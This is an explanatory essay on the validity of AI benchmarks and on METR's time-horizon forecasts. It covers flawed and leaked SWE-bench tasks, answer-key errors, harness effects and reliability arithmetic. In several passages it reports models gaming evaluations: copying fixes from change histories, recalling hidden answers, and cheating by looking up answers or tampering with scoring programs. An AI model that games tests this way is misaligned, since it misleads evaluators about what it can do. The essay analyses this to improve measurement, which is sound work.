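In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention. In one case the tests required a function with a particular name, so an agent that fixed the fault but gave its function another name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes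 to faults that the description left out.

Flaws like these lower a model's score. But the problems and their solutions are public, and models train on public code, so a model may score higher because it has already seen the answers. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recall details of some problems or their official solutions. Given a short snippet of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. It also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required a parameter that the description did not specify, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled that parameter from the project's release notes.

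Faulty tests and leaked answers reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the official repair knows unstated details that an equally good programmer would not. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems without remembering the answers, the highest score possible without memorization would be about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so much of any further gain was likely to come from memory.

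OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Most of the problems were again overly strict tests or vague descriptions, but some tests passed incomplete repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The estimates are compatible because OpenAI's also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

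If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have earned at least ten of those points on broken tasks. It could have passed them because the tests were lax, or because it had memorized the answers or looked them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories.

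Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays figures from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor sealed off the histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, which suggests that copying had inflated it by about 14 points. Tasks with looked-up repairs had accounted for about 55 points, so the model could evidently have solved most of them by itself.

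### Errors in the answer key

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The hardest, Tier 4, are research-level. Keeping problems secret protects them from leaks but also means few outsiders can notice a mistake. In May 2026, Epoch disclosed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch published a second version a month later, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

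The errors in the first version of FrontierMath had mostly held scores down, since a model that found the right answer to a problem with a wrong answer key received no credit. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores went up after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. A forecaster who plots an old model's score on the first version beside a new model's score on the second will mistake the effect of the correction for progress. Epoch rescored some earlier models on the corrected set, which avoids this problem only for those models.

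### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model on its launch day in September 2026, 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a second one, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness.

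The two figures are useful for different purposes, and neither is the true score. The standard harness suits comparisons between models because it gives every company's model the same minimal conditions. The adapter is closer to how customers use the model, and arguably to the human test, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The foundation also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run its own programs, but it cautions that the human testers had no such tools.

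Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the difference between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra had scored 62.7%. Astra's gain on that harness was still large, at about 55 points, but the other 37 points of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

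### Tasks that a program can mark

The coding, mathematics and game benchmarks all consist of tasks that a program can mark, which Naam said benchmark makers need. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives automatic checking as a reason that mathematics is such a clear test of reasoning. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that many workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

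Reinforcement learning also relies on tasks that a program can grade. A researcher who helped create METR's time-horizon measure has explained that any such task can serve as a training environment, so a benchmark that didn't overstate models' abilities at all would have to be more realistic than the environments AI companies build for themselves, which is hard to achieve. Training in those environments can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen the benchmark's questions, so keeping the questions secret, the usual remedy for leaks, doesn't prevent the problem.

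The same researcher also says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. Scores on such tasks will probably rise quickly, even if models are making very little progress on work that nobody expected them to manage soon.

All of these are worries about construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, recording what ability each was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed from the results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Almost half of the definitions that creators gave for the ability were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that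 are easy to work with by hand. A good score on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses most tests of today's agents. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. Even a test built from realistic tasks can be invalid. SWE-bench took its problems from real projects, and this caused some of its faults, because maintainers had written the tests to check one particular repair, not to judge every possible solution.

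ARC-AGI-1 was meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but it also rewarded a different ability. The best entry in its 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly with programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist this kind of search. A version of o3 that scored 53% on the old puzzles scored 3% on the new ones. The new puzzles are also harder for people, but people still solved most of them.

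By September 2026 the third test in the series had a near-perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim was limited to the benchmark, and ARC Prize also said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

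### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from history to law, became saturated in about five years. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately get is around 93%. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

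The slowdown near the top can occur even when models are improving at a steady rate. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions wrong and this share halves every year. Its yearly scores would be 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the annual gain would shrink from 20 points to 2.5. A forecaster can correct for this by plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale, but this stops working once most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions, because the line then flattens even if models are still improving.

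Tier 4 of FrontierMath is now nearly saturated. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98%, which corresponds to one miss on the 41 unpublished problems out of 43. The next model can improve by at most one problem, even if it is far better at mathematics. Second Thoughts pointed out that switching to a harder test doesn't continue the old trend. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, intended as a successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, but nobody can say how 44.7% on that test compares with 90% on MMLU.

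### Why the scores still count for something

Even with all of these cases, test results may give a roughly fair picture of progress, or even understate it. Wrong answer keys and overly strict tests deny credit for correct work. Weak elicitation, meaning a test setup that fails to bring out what a model can do, also lowers scores. When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, it found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted its earliest moves once the record grew too long. Changing two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but it also uses the changed settings in its own products.

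Scores have also risen on tests with quite different weaknesses, which is a further argument for trusting them. Memorised repairs might explain a gain on SWE-bench, but they can't help a model play an unfamiliar game or solve an unpublished mathematics problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the statistical version of this argument. If several tests of mathematical reasoning measure the same thing, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely linked to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A researcher needs both, because if every score rises together whatever the test is about, models are clearly getting better at something, but the scores alone don't show what it is.

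This is good evidence that the gains are not all due to leaks and errors. It does much less to address the worry about selection, because nearly all of these tests use tasks that a program can mark, and training on such tasks could raise all the scores at once.

Overstated scores distort a forecast more if the overstatement is growing. Suppose the length of task an agent can handle appears to double every four months, and tests now overstate this length fourfold. If they have always overstated it fourfold, the doubling time is correct and any forecast date is two doublings, or eight months, too early. But if the overstatement grew from nothing to fourfold over the past two years, it accounts for two of the six apparent doublings. The true doubling time is then six months, and a further thousandfold rise would take five years instead of three years and four months. To tell these cases apart,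 researchers would have to keep testing agents on work that no program can grade, for instance by asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept code that had passed its tests.

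## How does the time-horizon method produce a date?

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to maintain a single trend as models reach the top scores on existing benchmarks. It expresses every result in terms of how long a skilled person would take to do the work. Because this unit isn't tied to a particular test, METR can add harder tasks as models improve and still plot old and new models on one chart. Forecasters rely heavily on that chart. The AI Futures Project has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes this praise and argues that it is undeserved.

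METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the measure. Agents seemed to have the skills and knowledge for most individual steps of a job, but failed mainly at stringing many steps together. If so, a task's length should predict fairly well whether an agent will finish it. METR found that the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether agents succeeded.

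### From a set of tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Time Horizon 1.1, the set METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. The short ones amount to looking up a fact, and the longest would take a person more than a working day.

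METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. People typically make about four attempts at each task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (multiply the times together and take the nth root, where n is the number of successes), which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If the only two successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.

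Next, METR runs each agent on each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before the scores go into the analysis. How long an agent takes doesn't affect its horizon, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, although people often read it that way.

METR now has a success rate for every agent on every task, along with a human time for every task. For each agent it fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

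ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The left-hand side, also written logit(p), is the logarithm of the odds. The number α is higher for a more capable agent, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the odds are even and the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

Two published figures are enough to reconstruct one of these curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over these 3.4 doublings in task length, so β is about 0.4, and each doubling cuts the odds of success by about a third. Opus 4.5 should therefore succeed on about 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and about 60%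 of tasks half as long. Because the curve is this shallow, the model should fail many tasks shorter than its horizon and complete many longer ones.

A 50% success rate can also hide a lot of variation between tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and succeeded on some runs and failed on others for the rest.

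### From many curves to a trend

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, then fits a straight line to the models that were the best available when they came out. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and dividing one by the slope gives the doubling time.

The table below gives the main results. Most come from METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, which also lists the estimates from the earlier set of 170 tasks. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Lee. METR obtains the confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing its tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve.

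| Model | Date | Earlier task set | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
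| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not measured | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | Not measured | At least 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |

The first five rows predate a correction. In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

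The estimated doubling time depends on the trend line's start date. METR gives 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A shorter window is better at detecting a recent change of pace, but it includes fewer models. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR was relying on only six data points when it first suggested, in 2025, that growth might have sped up in 2024.

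Replacing some of the tasks also changed the measured growth rate. On the earlier set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The models hadn't changed, but on the new tasks the estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it chose them without rigid selection criteria. It changed its testing software at the same time, but this had much less effect. Three models that METR ran on the new tasks with both the old and new software got almost the same horizons.

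### A date for a month of work

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an agent will have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025, so the horizon has to grow 31-fold, which is just under five doublings.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
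|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |

The three dates span 17 months, even though they come from the same method and starting point. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. The 89-day line would reach a one-month horizon in late October 2026 if Opus 4.5's true horizon were at the top of its confidence interval, and in late April 2027 if it were at the bottom. Applying the full 20% correction to the starting point delays the dates by one to two months. The correction probably also makes the line a little flatter, because it lowered the estimates for recent models in particular.

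Later models provide only weak evidence about which line is right. When Opus 4.6 came out, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, the three lines had reached roughly 9.5, 8 and 7 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours that covers all three. Mythos Preview provides stronger evidence. METR tested it in March and estimated at least 16 hours, a level the 89-day line doesn't reach until April 2026 and the 196-day line doesn't reach until October. This favours the fast line, or a faster one, if the estimate is sound, but METR doesn't consider its measurements reliable beyond 16 hours.

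The calculation's first assumption is that growth stays exponential. METR reports that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, as METR says, so a good fit so far can't rule out growth levelling off later.

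*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing that companies pay for. While that share is small, a company can multiply the computing used for reinforcement learning many times over by moving it from other uses, but once the share is large, that computing can grow only about as fast as the total budget. The author still expected AGI within about three years at the median, despite the predicted slowdown.

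The arithmetic also assumes that a month-long task is the right target, which is debatable. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would therefore count as a one-hour task repeated, not as a thousand-hour task. Much of what people do in a month is more like the mathematics problems, so an agent with a one-day horizon might already handle a good deal of it.

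### How long do the tasks really take people?

The accuracy of the vertical axis depends on human completion times, many of which METR never measured. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timing for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are much rarer among the longest tasks, which matter most for a forecast. METR had them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

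As with overstated scores, a constant error in these times would only shift a date, while one that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose the one-hour labels are correct but tasks labelled 32 hours really take 16, with the error growing steadily in between. Five apparent doublings of the time horizon would then be only four, and an apparent doubling time of 89 days would really be 111 days. Nobody can tell whether the estimates are wrong in this way, or even whether they are too long or too short, without paying people to spend days on the tasks.

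METR's measured times come from contractors who are new to each task, whereas a program's maintainers already know the code and work much faster on it. METR accepts that its times probably overstate what an expert would need in her normal job, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If maintainers were five times faster, for example, a month of a maintainer's work would be a five-month task on METR's scale. An agent would reach it 2.3 doublings later than a one-month task, which is about seven months at the fastest doubling time and fifteen at the slowest.

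Leaving out failed attempts probably has the opposite effect and can make a hard task look shorter than it is. People who would have needed the longest are the most likely to give up, so the average covers the quicker ones.

Half of Witkin's complaint is about who the contractors are. He calls the human sample exceedingly small and biased, describes its members as METR's peers, and thinks METR has been less open about this than about its other weaknesses. METR now describes them as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom went to one of the world's top 100 universities. With around four attempts at a task, one unusual person can shift its label noticeably. Still, random errors tend to average out over 228 tasks, and a group that was uniformly too fast or too slow would shift the trend's level but not its slope. The objection is strongest against statements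 like "this model can do five hours of human work", because the five hours are how long the work takes a rather particular set of people.

### What happens when agents pass nearly everything?

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its interval extends to 66 hours. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, wrote of that result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

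The formula shows why the estimates become so unstable. With the slope of 0.4 from the Opus 4.5 curve, an agent that completes 60% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours, while one that completes 70% has a horizon of about 68 hours. With 31 long tasks, that ten-point difference is about three tasks, so three results can double the estimated horizon. At the lower end of the scale, where METR has many more tasks on both sides of the 50% point, three results hardly change the estimate.

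Cheating, such as looking up an answer or tampering with the scoring program, makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the agent had cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Either choice is reasonable, since an agent that cheats has not done the task but might have been able to. METR said that the figures weren't robust. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, so at 89 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule alone would move a forecast by more than a year.

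In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus is unimpressed by talk of a broken chart because the tasks run out only at the 50% standard, leaving plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. A stricter standard would keep the existing tasks useful for longer, but METR says that a very strict one, such as 99%, would require many more tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could then swing the result.

The other remedy is to use longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and that it has to build much longer ones. This is expensive because every task needs an automatic scorer and, ideally, several people willing to spend weeks on it. In the essay *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues would manage to write similar software tasks that could measure agents through the end of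 2026.

The same essay gives a reason to think the measured horizons were too low. By February 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run) and had ported a very large game. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would naively suggest. These projects can't replace a measurement, because they were extremely well specified and people hear about the ones that worked, but they make it hard to believe that the best agents that month had horizons of only half a day.

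### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a curve that could rise at any rate but never fall, and that was the same for every system. In a fuller version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, which they estimated from which systems solved it. They then fitted their versions and METR's to four-fifths of the data at a time, and theirs predicted the remaining fifth better.

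The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for these systems than one that takes 3 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

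GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, so nearly all the growth between them took place on the flat stretch, where a small improvement in ability would have produced a large rise in the horizon. The trends that start in 2023 and 2024 both include models from that stretch, which may account for some of their speed.

A rough check is to use only models with horizons above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320. The horizon therefore doubled about every 113 days, slower than the 89-day trend but faster than the 131-day one. Two models make a very crude trend, but the fast growth of 2025 evidently wasn't just an effect of the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They note that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate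 horizons, so nothing in its formula forces the points onto a line.

For forecasts, the concern is the long tasks. The statisticians could find the flat stretch because METR had plenty of short tasks, but it had so few tasks longer than eight hours that nobody knows the curve's shape between a day and a month. There might be another flat stretch, where agents that can manage day-long tasks soon manage week-long ones. Or the curve might steepen, because a month-long project involves something a day-long task never tests, such as noticing in the third week that the plan was wrong.

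Lewis (2026) makes a more general version of the objection, which also applied to school levels, arguing in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This is a fair objection to claims like "AI is getting better exponentially", but a weaker one to a forecast of the horizon itself, because someone who asks when agents will complete month-long software tasks has chosen hours as the unit and needs no other. The forecast can still be wrong if the trend changes, but the lack of a perfect scale doesn't make it meaningless.

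### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Witkin's other main criticism is that the tasks are so contrived that the results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He takes much of his evidence from METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, and none involves cooperating or competing with anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often try again, but it may not be able to on a company's live system.

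METR concedes most of this. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that agents did worse on the messier ones, and that performance dropped substantially when METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. In its 2025 announcement, METR had already warned that agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, and that it was unclear how the horizon related to real-world effects.

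METR's better answer is that its follow-up work on other domains found similar exponential growth, starting from different levels. If that pattern holds generally, messy work is further behind on a similar trend, and a forecaster can convert the gap into a delay. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter, the delay is 6.6 doublings, which is about 19 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days and about three and a half years if it doubles every 196 days.

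That answer works only if the untidy domains are on a similar path, and the evidence for this comes largely from other benchmarks, which also need scoring rules. Naam argues that the path differs, because task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google fall well below the extrapolations and the gap is widening. Witkin's "almost nothing" is still too strong, because human time does predict which software tasks an agent will complete, and the horizon has grown far too much for a biased sample of contractors to explain. But a date read off METR's line applies to well-specified, automatically scored software tasks, and a forecaster who extends it to a whole job needs separate evidence for doing so.

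### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a chart with longer tasks to replace its public one, which had gained no new models since Mythos Preview in May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that pace, starting again from Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach a working month in late May 2027, between the two soonest dates in the earlier table. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed again, and the last change in tasks altered the doubling time by a fifth.

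Even so, the result is evidence against the expectation that growth would have slowed back to a doubling every seven months by now. It also gives little support to the idea that growth keeps getting faster, since a doubling time of 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. Like the earlier estimates, these may become less accurate as tasks get longer.

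The update also includes more open-ended tasks, chosen because automating AI research would require judgment as well as coding. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, though secondary accounts of the update disagree on this. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

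The time-horizon method can't yet produce a date for some kinds of work, such as designing evaluations. If models fail every attempt, the fitted curve has no reliable 50% point, and there is no series of earlier results to extrapolate from. A forecaster can assume that judgment will follow coding after some delay, but she would be guessing the length of that delay. She could start measuring once a model had designed a few useful evaluations, but she would need results from several more generations of models to fit a trend.

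## How reliable are agents, and why does it matter for forecasts?

If METR's trend continues, agents will succeed at about half of month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028. That failure rate is acceptable for some work but too high for a lot of it. To predict when agents could do a particular job, a forecaster therefore also needs to know what failure rate the job allows and how much longer agents will take to reach it.

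### When is half enough?

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and an agent that succeeds half the time tries it first. If she can check the result in 20 minutes, she spends an average of 140 minutes per task, because she checks every result and redoes half of the tasks herself. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to 300 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. An agent with a 50% success rate saves her time only if checking takes less than half as long as doing the work.

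This assumes that she notices every failure. If she misses one failure in ten, about one in eleven of the results she accepts will be wrong. If the agent succeeded 95% of the time and she missed failures at the same rate, only about one in 190 of the results she accepted would be wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish assistants, whose work a person approves before it takes effect, from unattended systems, whose output is final. They think human review explains how coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, but is unacceptable as an unattended system. American aviation regulators set a far stricter standard, aiming for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

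When a program can check the result, retrying can raise an agent's success rate, but by less than it would if the attempts were independent. Attempts by the same model at the same task tend to turn out the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if METR's runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying would probably get it to succeed on only about two-thirds of them.

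### From 50% to 99%

On METR's original tasks, the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 50% success rate on tasks of 289 minutes and 80% on tasks of 27 minutes. The same curve gives 95% on tasks of about two minutes and 99% on tasks of about seven seconds. Each halving of task length adds about 0.405 to the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, and reaching ln 19, or 2.94, takes 7.3 halvings from 289 minutes. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which takes 11.3 halvings.

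Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T50 is the 50% horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks should complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten.

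| Required success rate | Opus 4.5's horizon, logistic curve | Opus 4.5's horizon, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, his curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. For Opus 4.5, its prediction is more than three times METR's estimate. At 99%, the two curves differ by a factor of nearly 40, almost entirely because they use different formulas. Both formulas have to match the data around the middle, where agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, but there is little data to constrain them at 99%.

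In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted a third formula to METR's data, the Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. It fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, and each curve did better for seven of the 14 models he compared. But Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

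### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

Measuring such a horizon takes far more tasks than METR has. An agent that fails one task in ten still has a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row, so 30 straight successes are only weak evidence that its failure rate is lower. To show with similar confidence that an agent fails less than one task in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 straight successes on varied tasks of roughly the same length, and METR's whole set has 228 tasks of all lengths.

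Errors in the tasks are a bigger obstacle, because adding more tasks doesn't remove them. Suppose 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible to pass, perhaps because the scoring program rejects correct answers. Even a perfect agent would then score only 98% at every length, so no agent would appear to have a 99% horizon. Keeping errors well below 1% would be very hard, given that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU are faulty and the rates in some coding benchmarks are much higher.

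METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, concludes that its data are too limited to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

### How errors add up over a long task

Ord took the good fit of his curve as a hint that agents fail at long tasks because these may consist of many steps, all of which have to succeed. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.99^20, or about 82%, and its chance of completing 69 steps is about 50%. To complete 20 steps with 99% reliability, it would need to get each one right 99.95% of the time.

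The same arithmetic can make small improvements look dramatic. An agent that cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step has a 50% chance of completing about 138 steps without an error, up from 69, though a person watching any single step would hardly notice the difference.

Multiplying the steps together assumes that every mistake is fatal. If an agent fixes a share r of its mistakes, and gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing n steps becomes

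(p + (1 − p)·r)^n

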